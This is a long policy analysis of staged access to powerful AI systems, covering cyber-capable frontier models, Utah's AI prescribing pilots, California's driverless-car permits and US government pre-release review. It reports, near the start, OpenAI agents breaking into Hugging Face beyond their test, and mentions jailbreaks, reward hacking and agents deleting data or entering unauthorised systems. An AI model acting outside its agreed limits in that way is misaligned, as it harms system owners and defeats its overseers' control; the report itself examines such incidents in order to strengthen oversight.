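The protection against malfunction was weaker. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6-Cyber on 10 August, about three weeks after discovering that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved, but OpenAI acknowledged that models with fewer safeguards carry more risk from misalignment as well as misuse. It responded by "strongly encouraging" members to let an automatic reviewer check an agent's risky actions. A requirement would have been better, because the members most likely to ignore the advice may also be the least careful.

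### The release of GPT-6

A few days before the Daybreak announcement, OpenAI had delayed its next model, Astra, after its tests suggested that Astra might reach the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold, the higher of two levels in the company's safety policy. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that it had. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. No earlier OpenAI model had reached this level, and the policy requires stronger safeguards before OpenAI releases such a model.

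The release began two days later. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the model went first to a limited set of organisations in the Daybreak programme and was due to reach paying ChatGPT users and software developers "in the coming days". The Star's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra model with cyber guardrails* (2026) reported that both groups got a version with the most advanced hacking abilities withheld. A small group of trusted testers kept access to those abilities.

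The first stage of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rollout lasted a few days. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described it as a chance for businesses to fix vulnerabilities, but organisations typically take about three months to install a fix for an exploited flaw. OpenAI also told Fortune (2026) that a limited start would let it add computing capacity for "a very large model", which explains such a short stage much better. OpenAI instead gave defenders a head start by keeping the advanced abilities out of the general version.

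On 5 November OpenAI released those abilities in a specialist model, GPT-6 Cyber. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that researchers used it to find 81 unknown, high-severity vulnerabilities in Firefox. They also built working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, 588 of them new, in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. That was more than five times as many Linux vulnerabilities as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol. These exploits could give someone with an ordinary account complete control of a machine.

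OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Cyber to only a few approved Daybreak Red customers and planned to extend access to the rest of the tier over the following weeks. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the limits that researchers set. If that training works, it addresses the fault behind the break-in at Hugging Face, where agents went beyond their test. The first customers could supply good evidence of whether it works, because they would use the model on real systems with defined boundaries.

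### Organisations or individuals

Anthropic's figure of 200 counts organisations and can't be compared directly with OpenAI's "thousands" of people, so the smaller number doesn't show that Anthropic was more cautious. David Lindner, the security executive who commented on the Mythos leak, thought that thousands of people probably had access across the first 40 organisations. Glasswing may therefore have exposed Mythos to as many people as OpenAI's programme reached, or more.

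The risk from stolen accounts depends on how many people have access and how well they protect their accounts. Suppose each account has a 0.1% chance of being stolen in a year. The chance of at least one theft among n accounts is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 18% for 200 accounts and 99% for 5,000. If hardware keys cut the risk per account to 0.01%, the chance for 5,000 accounts falls to about 39%. Good account security can thus offset some of the risk of a large programme, but a developer that admits thousands of people should expect some accounts to be stolen and plan for it.

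Organisations offer some protection that individuals don't, because an employer can supervise its staff and has a contract and a reputation to lose. But a person who applies under their own name is easier to hold responsible than one of 5,000 employees who share a company's access. Individual access also reaches people who are left off invitation lists, such as volunteers who maintain important open-source software.

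The companies' methods also differ in which test results carry over from one release to another. Anthropic's Mythos and Fable share a model, so a test of the model's honesty or care applies to both, though tests of the safeguards don't. OpenAI trains its cyber models separately to add skills and reduce refusals, so it has to test them again. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in one test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributes to shorter reports. OpenAI also has a separate model for the life sciences, GPT-Rosalind, while Anthropic adjusts the safeguards on Mythos for that field.

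By autumn the two companies' approaches had become more similar. Anthropic was taking applications instead of relying on invitations, and OpenAI was giving its most dangerous model to selected customers first. Both also reached more defenders through other companies' products. OpenAI's partners, such as Accenture and Cisco, use its models in their work for customers, but OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) specifies that the customers don't get direct access. Shao reports that Google has joined them with Fairwind, a programme that lets vetted defenders use its Gemini 4 Argon model without cybersecurity restrictions.

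### Were the gates stated beforehand?

OpenAI comes closer to having a proper gate. It had defined the Critical threshold before it built Astra, it delayed the model when early tests came near the threshold, and its policy then required stronger safeguards. The weakness is that a danger threshold determines when a developer needs better safeguards, but not when those safeguards are good enough.

Anthropic, by contrast, said in April that wider release would depend on safeguards, but gave no way to measure them. When it later said it intended to loosen restrictions, it did not specify what conditions had to be met first. In June it said it hoped to narrow the biology restrictions "as soon as possible", and in August it announced that it had done so.

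The companies also disagree on what counts as a dangerous model. On 1 September, OpenAI placed Astra at its highest level for cybersecurity. The same day, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its strongest model for hacking but still within the lower risk category of its own framework. The companies use different scales and their models may also differ in ability, so outsiders can't easily tell which explains the different ratings.

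Both companies also widened access on a schedule instead of making each step conditional on results. In April, OpenAI planned to go from hundreds of testers to thousands "within weeks", and in November it planned to go from some Red customers to all of them over the "coming weeks". A schedule is convenient for customers, but it sets the date of the next step before anyone has seen the results of the current one. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI could have promised instead to admit the remaining customers after, say, 10,000 monitored tasks with no serious action outside the agreed limits. By the rule of three, that would put the rate of such actions below about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence.

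### Did either company publish a missed-harm rate?

Anthropic published several figures for how often its safeguards interrupt people, but much less on how often the safeguards fail. At the June launch, it reported that one partner's harmful requests had all been unsuccessful, but not how many there were. The 99% figure in July covers a single technique. Its announcements of the August and September changes, both of which loosened the safeguards, give no failure rate.

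OpenAI's 1.5% figure for the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol is closer to a missed-harm rate, because it measures how often the model completes requests that OpenAI wants to reserve for specialists. But OpenAI designed the test to compare the tiers, and it doesn't measure how often a determined attacker succeeds after many attempts. The jailbreak and prompt injection results in Astra's system card are more useful for that.

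A better report would compare results on one fixed set of harmful requests, including disguised ones, before and after each change. If Anthropic had reported that fallbacks fell by 85% while missed harmful requests rose from 2 to 3 in 1,000, most people would probably have welcomed the change. They would have judged it very differently if missed requests had risen to 40 in 1,000. The company could keep the requests secret and have CAISI or AISI confirm the numbers.

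### What set the pace

OpenAI's delay of Astra is the clearest example of a company letting evidence determine when it widened access. The delay came at a bad time for OpenAI because Anthropic released Fable 5.1 first. Gulf News' *New GPT-6 Astra model promises powerful automation with tighter safeguards* reported that OpenAI had also paused some model development for two weeks that summer. Anthropic's two-month wait between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 is another example, since Anthropic used the time to build the safeguards it had named as a condition.

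Competition probably influenced when the safeguards loosened. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because its safeguards often interrupted them. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) also reported that many people expected Anthropic to file for its stock market launch that month. This doesn't show that the September changes were unsafe, and Anthropic had told Axios in June that it was starting out conservatively. A company sees at once when false alarms drive customers away, but a missed attack can stay hidden for months, so a published miss rate is most valuable when the company is under pressure to loosen its safeguards.

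Both companies also argue that defenders are running out of time. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a limited period before advanced hacking abilities become widely available. This is a strong argument for admitting more defenders quickly and helping them fix what they find. It gives no reason to hurry the general release of the same abilities, which would close the window sooner.

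The government changed access most abruptly. In June it stopped both Anthropic models over a jailbreak that gave attackers little help, and it then decided who got Mythos back. In September a Canadian hospital with excellent security still couldn't use Mythos 5.1, while a less careful American company could apply. Anthropic was trying to extend access to partners abroad but had to coordinate with the government first.

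## Staged permissions for AI prescribing and driverless cars

Anthropic and OpenAI mostly chose their own deployment stages in 2026, but a company that wants its AI system to prescribe medicine in Utah or drive passengers around California needs permission from a public agency. The agency approves limits in advance and can withdraw its permission.

### Utah's two prescribing pilots

Utah's licensing laws reserve prescribing for qualified people. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can sign an agreement that relaxes particular rules for one company for a limited time, an arrangement often called a regulatory sandbox. The office must work with the agency that regulates the field to grant an agreement, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* reports that the state plans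 to gather data and eventually present it to legislators.

Doctronic, a health technology company, signed its agreement in October 2025. The text, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), allows its system to renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The system cannot start a new medicine or change a treatment plan. A renewal has four steps:

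1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the medicine's label or bottle.
2. The system checks Surescripts, a prescription database, for a more recent prescription. If the dose or schedule has changed, a clinician takes over.
3. The system asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any laboratory tests that are due.
4. It applies clinical guidelines, then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the case to a physician.

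Nolla Health's acne pilot, described earlier, goes further because its system issues new prescriptions. It also covers far fewer medicines.

| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted task | Renewing existing prescriptions | Issuing and refilling acne prescriptions for adults |
| Medicines | More than 170, with no controlled substances | A short list of topical treatments |
| Physician approves beforehand | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
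| Physician reviews every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient, daily |
| Later checks | 5–10% of renewals, monthly | A sample, weekly |
| Condition for moving on | Measures named, but no pass marks | 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval |

Unlike Doctronic's pilot, Nolla's has to meet a performance standard before it can expand. Doctronic must report how often physicians agree with its system, but the terms of its pilot set no minimum rate. The company moves to the next phase once it has treated enough patients.

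### What the first patients can establish

By the rule of three, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3% after 100 patients without a serious error, and 0.6% after 500. For Doctronic's larger stages, the bound is 1.2% after 250 patients and 0.24% after 1,250. These figures assume one prescription per patient and that the reviewing physicians notice every error.

Doctronic's figures are less reassuring for any particular medicine. If its first 250 patients were spread evenly over more than 170 medicines, each medicine would have one or two patients. If 2% of patients take a certain blood thinner, only 25 of the first 1,250 would have renewed it. Even with no errors in those 25 renewals, the true error rate for that drug could still be about 11%. The agreement requires review only for the first 250 patients overall. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary, instead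 describes a stricter rule in which physicians check the first 250 renewals of each class of drug, which would be a better design.

Evidence also builds more slowly once physicians check only a sample. If they review 5% of renewals, 10,000 renewals provide 500 reviewed cases. A clean sample of that size would put the bound at 0.6%, looser than the 0.24% available before sampling began. The state could fix this by having physicians review every renewal of the riskiest drugs and very few renewals of vitamin D.

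Nolla's 95% pass mark distinguishes good systems from poor ones fairly well. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, the company says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases. A system with a true agreement rate of 96% has about a 79% chance of scoring at least 95 out of 100, while one with a true rate of 90% has about a 6% chance. But all disagreements count equally toward the pass mark. Five disagreements could all be about which of two suitable creams to use, or one of them could be about a cream that is unsafe in pregnancy.

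Physicians may also be reluctant to disagree with an AI system. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes an experiment in which 652 adults judged a malpractice case against a radiologist who had missed a patient's brain bleed. When no AI system was involved, 56.3% sided with the patient, compared with 72.9% when a system had flagged the bleeding. A physician who expects juries to react this way has a reason to accept the system's answer, which would raise the agreement rate without making the system better. Reviewers could reduce this bias by writing down their own decisions before seeing the system's.

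### Why error rates this high can be tolerable

A 3% error rate would be unacceptable for chemotherapy, but a mistake with an acne cream usually means irritated skin or a treatment that doesn't work, and the patient can stop using it. During the first stage, a physician can also catch the mistake before the patient gets the cream. The 3% is therefore an upper limit on the error rate the system might have, not an estimate of how many patients it has harmed.

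Renewals have a different justification. The patient has already taken the medicine, and going without it can be dangerous. Doctronic's proposal cites estimates that patients' failure to take medicines as prescribed costs $100 billion to $300 billion a year in direct healthcare spending. It also notes that all but five Utah counties have at least some areas with too few primary care physicians. For a patient who would otherwise run out of blood pressure tablets, an imperfect renewal service may be safer than none.

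This argument is weaker for some drugs on Doctronic's list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. A patient whose kidney function has worsened since the last prescription may need a different dose, and a mistake with a blood thinner could cause serious bleeding. A narrower starting set would have left these drugs for later.

Both companies remain liable for harm. Nolla's agreement with the Utah Department of Commerce prohibits terms of service that limit the company's liability for harm from the system's outputs, and requires it to share data with state-vetted outside auditors. Companies such as Doctronic must also carry malpractice insurance that explicitly covers the system's clinical outputs, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026). This gives insurers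 their own reason to examine the error rate, since they have to pay for mistakes.

### The medical board's objections

The strongest opposition to the Doctronic pilot came from the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which helps license the state's doctors. On 20 April 2026, the board wrote to the state, complaining among other things about how late it had learned of the agreement. It strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce replied for the state the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), noting that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter.

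The complaint about consultation is serious. In its proposal, Doctronic promised to share its results with the board and described the pilot as a chance for the board to learn. Board members could have suggested pass marks or a shorter list of drugs before the first patient enrolled. Nolla later worked with the board before launching, so the state or the companies seem to have learned from the dispute.

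Another objection, from a critic quoted in Drug Topics (2026), is that Doctronic's system cannot measure a patient's blood pressure before renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, whereas a pharmacist can. Supporters reply that doctors often renew prescriptions without seeing the patient either. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) similarly considered whether Doctronic should need access to patients' health records by weighing the records' advantages against the information clinicians nationwide usually have when they renew a prescription.

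Comparing the system with ordinary practice is fair, but ordinary practice may be poor. If doctors renew lisinopril without a recent blood pressure reading, the state could require one for both their renewals and the system's. Patients can measure their blood pressure at home or in many pharmacies, so this would add little burden. Pharmacists already provide some protection because they can see that a renewal came from an AI system and refer it to a physician.

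Federal law may also limit what Utah can permit. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs the Food and Drug Administration's permission.

### Results so far

The best-known performance figures come from the companies and from work done before the pilots. Doctronic says its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). The agreement cites a study of 500 urgent-care video consultations in which the treatment plans matched in 99.2% of cases and the leading diagnosis in 81%. Doctronic's chief executive co-wrote the study. The study tested treatment choices for new complaints, which require different skills from noticing that an old prescription is no longer safe.

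The pilots should produce better evidence. Each month Doctronic must report how many renewals its system approved and refused, how often physicians agreed, and any complaints. It must also report harm from a renewal, but only harm "of which Participant becomes aware". A patient who has a bleed will probably go to a hospital, which may never tell Doctronic. The state could check for missed cases by comparing the list of renewals with hospital and insurance records.

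In October, Utah approved three more pilots, which Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, described as an expansion of a controversial programme. One is Nolla's, and the others cover prescription refills and exercise plans for pelvic floor therapy. In slides, the State of Utah asked experts to help evaluate about 40 further proposals and raised the idea of a "digital residency", in which the state would monitor an AI system much as a hospital supervises a newly qualified doctor.

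Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, said in December that the industry's biggest obstacle is proving that its tools work (Hughes, 2026, *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*). Utah's pilots could supply some of that proof if the state publishes error counts for each drug and the number of cases that physicians reviewed. Adding pilots before publishing those data reflects confidence in the process more than evidence about the systems.

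### Utah's draft law on review

On 24 November 2026 the state published draft legislation that defines when a clinician's review counts as meaningful. Nonalgorithmic explains that the clinician must assess the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it, and must have authority to change or reject it. Checking only a sample or checking afterwards doesn't count. The draft also excludes review by a clinician who has too many cases or too little time or information.

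Under this definition, only the first stage of each pilot has meaningful review. A system that acts without such review could operate only under an agreement like Doctronic's or Nolla's, and no agreement could waive malpractice liability. Whoever controls the system could face a malpractice claim, just as a doctor could.

The draft would therefore stop companies from calling the review of a weekly sample human oversight in the ordinary sense. Its rule about overworked reviewers also addresses a problem Anthropic found among Claude Code users, who caught fewer dangerous commands after approving many harmless ones. The state would still have to decide how many prescriptions a physician can properly review in an hour.

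### California's ladder of permits

Driverless taxis in California need permission from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether it may carry passengers and charge fares.

| Permit | Agency | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | DMV | The car drives itself while a trained person sits ready to take over |
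| Driverless testing | DMV | The car drives with nobody at the wheel |
| Deployment | DMV | Use by the public, outside testing |
| Pilot service | Public Utilities Commission | Passengers travel free |
| Deployment service | Public Utilities Commission | Passengers pay |

The commission has separate versions of its permits for cars with and without a driver. A deployment permit also defines a safe set by covering only a stated operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, hours and weather in which the company says its car can drive safely.

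Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022. Its permit covered up to 30 cars on selected streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at no more than 30 miles per hour and never in heavy rain or fog. Fewer people are at risk of being hit at those hours, and there is less traffic to block, though driving at night has its own dangers. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission voted three to one to let Cruise and its rival Waymo charge for rides throughout the city at any hour.

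Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, was slower to add motorways. It began driverless motorway trips for employees around Phoenix in January 2024, and opened motorway rides to the public in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco area in November 2025. A car that meets a situation it can't handle can usually stop on a quiet street, but stopping on a motorway may cause a crash. City driving therefore provides little evidence about how safely a car can stop on a motorway, which is the manoeuvre that matters most.

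### Waymo's crash record

By the end of September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculated that they had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury, and about 80% fewer causing any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities.

In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) divided the crashes Waymo had reported to federal regulators by the miles driven. For human drivers, they used police crash records and traffic estimates from the same areas, left out motorways, and adjusted for injuries not reported to the police. They counted crashes regardless of fault. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists.

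Waymo employees wrote the study, although others can check much of the data. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so beating it doesn't prove that Waymo's cars are safer than a sober person in a new car. Another study, with the insurer Swiss Re, partly addresses this by comparing Waymo's cars with recent human-driven models that have driver-assistance features. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 90% fewer injury claims.

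Waymo's record is too short to compare its death rate with that of human drivers. Human drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles, so they would have caused one or two over Waymo's 127 million miles. The RAND calculation requires 275 million miles without a death. Waymo's total also combines miles driven by several versions of its software. The record is strong evidence about injuries on city streets, but weaker evidence about deaths, motorways or the latest software update.

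Waymo has also had to correct faults. A driverless car recall is usually a software update, which Waymo often installs before filing the paperwork.

| Recall | Cars | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Two cars hit the same pickup truck, which was under tow |
| June 2024 | 672 | A car hit a telephone pole |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars passed stopped school buses |

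The two collisions with the pickup happened within minutes of each other. Cars that share software can all make the same mistake, whereas one human driver's mistake is weak evidence about how others will drive. This kind of failure happened on a wider scale during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when many Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked the roads while they waited for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Crash rates don't measure the harm from blocked roads, which could be serious if an ambulance were stuck behind the cars.

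### From one city to the next

Waymo enters a city in stages. Its staff first drive the streets to map them, then sit behind the wheel while the car drives itself. Waymo usually offers driverless rides to employees next, then to the public. Waymo's record in other cities is good evidence that the car can detect a cyclist or brake in time, but weaker evidence that it can handle snow, local road layouts or the hand signals of the city's police.

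One such gap involved school buses. In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted about 20 times that Waymo's cars had illegally passed its buses, some of them after a software update that should have fixed the problem. The fault may have existed in other cities too, but Austin's buses carry cameras that record passing cars, so the district could notice violations that other places might have missed. Expanding to a new city can therefore bring better monitoring as well as new conditions.

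A company could decide in advance how many miles it must drive in a new city to confirm that its earlier safety record holds there. Suppose human drivers in that city have four injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's earlier record suggests 80% fewer. Over two million miles, a fleet no safer than human drivers would average eight such crashes, and a fleet as safe as expected would average 1.6. If the test allows at most two crashes, the fleet no safer than humans has about a 1% chance of passing, and the safer fleet has about a 78% chance. It would take 100 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, about seven months to cover the two million miles.

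Seven months is practical. The company's record elsewhere justifies admitting the first passengers, and its local miles then justify growing the fleet. The gate should also cover local conditions that injury counts may miss, such as school buses, floods and power cuts.

### Cruise in 2023

Cruise lost its permission to operate less than 11 weeks after California widened it. A week after the commission's vote in August 2023, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. While the DMV investigated, it asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night.

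On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and didn't detect that she was underneath.

The next day, Cruise's staff met the DMV and played a video of the collision, but they didn't tell officials that the car had dragged her. The DMV later said it had seen only the part up to the first stop. A law firm hired by Cruise found that staff had relied on the video to show the dragging instead of describing it, and that a poor internet connection may have interrupted playback. Cruise's first report to federal regulators also left out the dragging.

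The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars endangered the public and that Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later and recalled 950 cars. In 2024 it agreed to pay $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service that December.

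The human driver caused the first impact, so a simple crash count would have made Cruise look less culpable than it was. The car's worst decision came after that impact, in a situation its designers hadn't anticipated. Cruise's incomplete disclosure made all its other figures harder to trust. A regulator that relies on companies' incident reports has to punish concealing a crash more severely than reporting one honestly, or companies will have a reason to stay silent.

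### Tesla's different starting set

Waymo began with a few mapped areas and cars that carry lidar (laser sensors), radar and cameras. Tesla began with driver-assistance software that relies mainly on cameras. Its customers were already using the software across the country, with a person responsible for the driving. This gives Tesla far more miles, but the crash rate over those miles reflects the software and an attentive driver together. If the driver prevents nine out of ten crashes that would otherwise happen, removing the driver would raise the crash rate tenfold.

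Tesla opened its taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a few cars, in a limited area, for invited passengers. An employee sat in the front passenger seat and could stop the car. Texas didn't require a special state permit at the time. A month later Tesla opened a service in the San Francisco area, where it had no permit for driverless testing. Those cars had a person at the wheel. In January 2026 Tesla began offering some rides in Austin without an employee in the car.

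A good first stage is one in which a person can intervene, if the company records every intervention and estimates what would have happened without it. Outsiders need those records too. Tesla has asked federal regulators to keep its crash descriptions confidential, so outsiders can count its crashes but can't easily judge their causes. Waymo's reports contain more detail, which makes its case for expansion easier to check.

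The two companies started with different technology and under different rules. The same Tesla service needed a driver in California but not in Texas, so the company could gather evidence on driverless operation in Texas. California could accept that evidence later, but it would first have to check that the roads, software and reporting were similar enough in the two states.

### What frontier models lack

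Regulators can calculate incident rates per mile driven or per prescription because both kinds of incident leave evidence. A crash leaves damaged cars and usually a witness, and a bad prescription leaves a pharmacy record, even if nobody connects it with the patient's illness. When somebody uses a language model to plan an attack, the developer may see only an ordinary-looking request. The number of such incidents is then unknown, so a rate calculated over billions of requests would mean little, however precise it looked.

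Driverless cars and AI prescribers can also be compared with humans. California can check whether a driverless car injures fewer people per mile than a human driver, and Utah can compare the prescribing system's decision with a physician's. Developers have no comparable baseline for how many criminals a public model may help, but they do for some other uses of frontier models. For example, a company could compare an AI agent that tests network security with human contractors doing the same work, counting how often each goes beyond the agreed targets.

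Reporting duties are stronger for cars. California gives companies that test driverless cars ten days to report any collision that causes injury or damage. Since January 2026 it has also required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents, but the requirement covers only a few kinds of grave event. Regulators learn about driverless cars largely from minor crashes, which happen often enough to reveal a trend. The equivalent for AI agents would be to report every confirmed case in which an agent deleted data without permission or entered a system outside its task.

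A permit also lets the regulator respond in a measured way. The DMV first asked Cruise to halve its fleet and later suspended its driverless permits. Utah can end Doctronic's agreement at any time and for any reason. By contrast, Anthropic could comply with the export controls of June 2026 only by suspending Fable 5 for everyone. A permit that listed Fable's abilities separately would have let the government withdraw permission for one and leave the rest available.

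A permit system for frontier models would work best against malfunctions in a defined job. For example, a regulator could allow an AI agent to maintain hospital software, require a report of every unauthorised action, and set the number of monitored tasks the agent must complete before it may work unsupervised. The system would be less effective against misuse, because attackers don't report successful attacks.

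## Government review before frontier models are released

A company needs permits to run driverless taxis in California, but no US law requires a permit to release a frontier AI model. In June 2026, President Trump issued an order under which developers can voluntarily show the government their strongest models before other outsiders get them. That summer, the government controlled releases much more than the order provided for.

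### The order of 2 June

The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) followed the arrival of models such as Mythos Preview. According to a summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026), these models raise concern because they can carry out complex cyber operations with little human input.

Agencies had 60 days to set up a review with four parts:

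1. **Benchmarks.** Agencies measure how good models are at hacking, using a classified process, and set a threshold.
2. **Designation.** A model that reaches the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the defence of military networks, makes this decision after consulting other officials.
3. **Early access.** A developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
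4. **Partner selection.** The developer and the government work together to choose the partners that get the model early.

The 30 days come before release to trusted partners, although some news reports describe them as coming before public release. For Mythos Preview, the period would have ended before the limited release in April, not before the public release of Fable 5 in June.

The order also rules out using this review to create a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. But this clause limits only the section of the order that sets up the review, so it does not affect the government's powers under other laws, such as export controls.

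The benchmarks cover only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking would not qualify as a covered frontier model, even if it could help someone make a biological weapon or tended to delete its users' files.

Another section requires agencies to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. This could correct the bias towards large companies in the early trusted access programmes.

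### Thirty days as a gate

The length of the window was a compromise. A draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

A fixed limit lets developers plan and prevents an agency from holding up a model indefinitely by never finishing its tests. Thirty days is also generous by current standards, since Apollo Research had three days to test GPT-6 Astra, and AISI found its first jailbreak of Fable 5 within hours.

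But the length of a review doesn't measure how much the testers have learned. Suppose a government team would find a serious jailbreak once in every 60 days of work, on average. It would have about a 61% chance of finding none in 30 days. By the rule of three, finding none in 30 days rules out only rates above about one every ten days. The order sets a maximum length but no minimum, so a developer could offer two days and still take part.

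The order also doesn't specify what happens if testers find a serious flaw on day 29. They have no right to extend the review, and the developer has no duty to wait. The order alone therefore gives the government information about a model but no power to block its release.

The window can also delay defenders, because it comes before trusted partners get the model. If an equally capable open model will appear in five months, a month of government-only access takes away a fifth of their head start. The loss is smaller if the government spends that month finding and fixing flaws, and the order creates a clearinghouse to coordinate such work.

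A better rule would end the review once testers complete an agreed set of tests, and extend it only if they find a flaw above a stated severity. The rule could keep 30 days as the normal limit and require written reasons for exceeding it.

### What the government did next

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
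| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request |
| 8 July | The administration clears GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |
| 3 August | A White House official confirms that the review framework is final |
| 4 August | Technology companies discuss the framework in Washington |
| 13 October | The framework is still unpublished |

The export controls, which led Anthropic to suspend both models for everyone, came ten days after the order. OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone at once, but its announcement described the first users as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes them as entities vetted by the federal government. Vetting would give the government more power than receiving a list of customers, because it could remove names from the list.

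OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. The order gives the government no say over when a model is released to the public, so this went beyond the review the order describes. The framework didn't exist yet, and no published criteria explain why 13 days were enough.

The framework met its August deadline, but the official who confirmed this gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not say who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

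Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended the meeting on 4 August. She described the document they reviewed as the current draft, a day after the official had called it final. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the document was still unpublished in September.

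### What CAISI tests

The government was testing models before the order. CAISI, the US testing centre, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. In the autumn it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

The centre works through voluntary agreements with developers. In May it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). These let it test models before and after release, including in classified settings. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, which helps testers learn what a model can do but not whether the public version's safeguards will hold.

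NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes the work of each team:

- The cyber team tests whether models can find vulnerabilities, develop exploits and automate attacks.
- The chemical and biological team tests skills such as designing biological molecules.
- The agent security team looks for jailbreaks, ways to hijack an agent, and reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task properly.
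- The frontier assessment team measures general abilities and works with developers on tests before release.

This review is broader than the order's because it includes biology and some kinds of malfunction. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the centre the lead on unclassified evaluations, while the order puts the NSA's director in charge of deciding which models are covered.

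CAISI has little power to act on what it finds. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the export controls, but that its results had little influence on the decision. Neither federal officials nor developers are legally required to follow its advice. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Fable and Mythos list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI, though outsiders can't tell whether CAISI reported any privately.

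The US centre for AI safety is also small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer reports $15 million for 2026 because it includes part of a government loan. At the end of September, none of the centre's six teams was hiring.

### What the centre publishes

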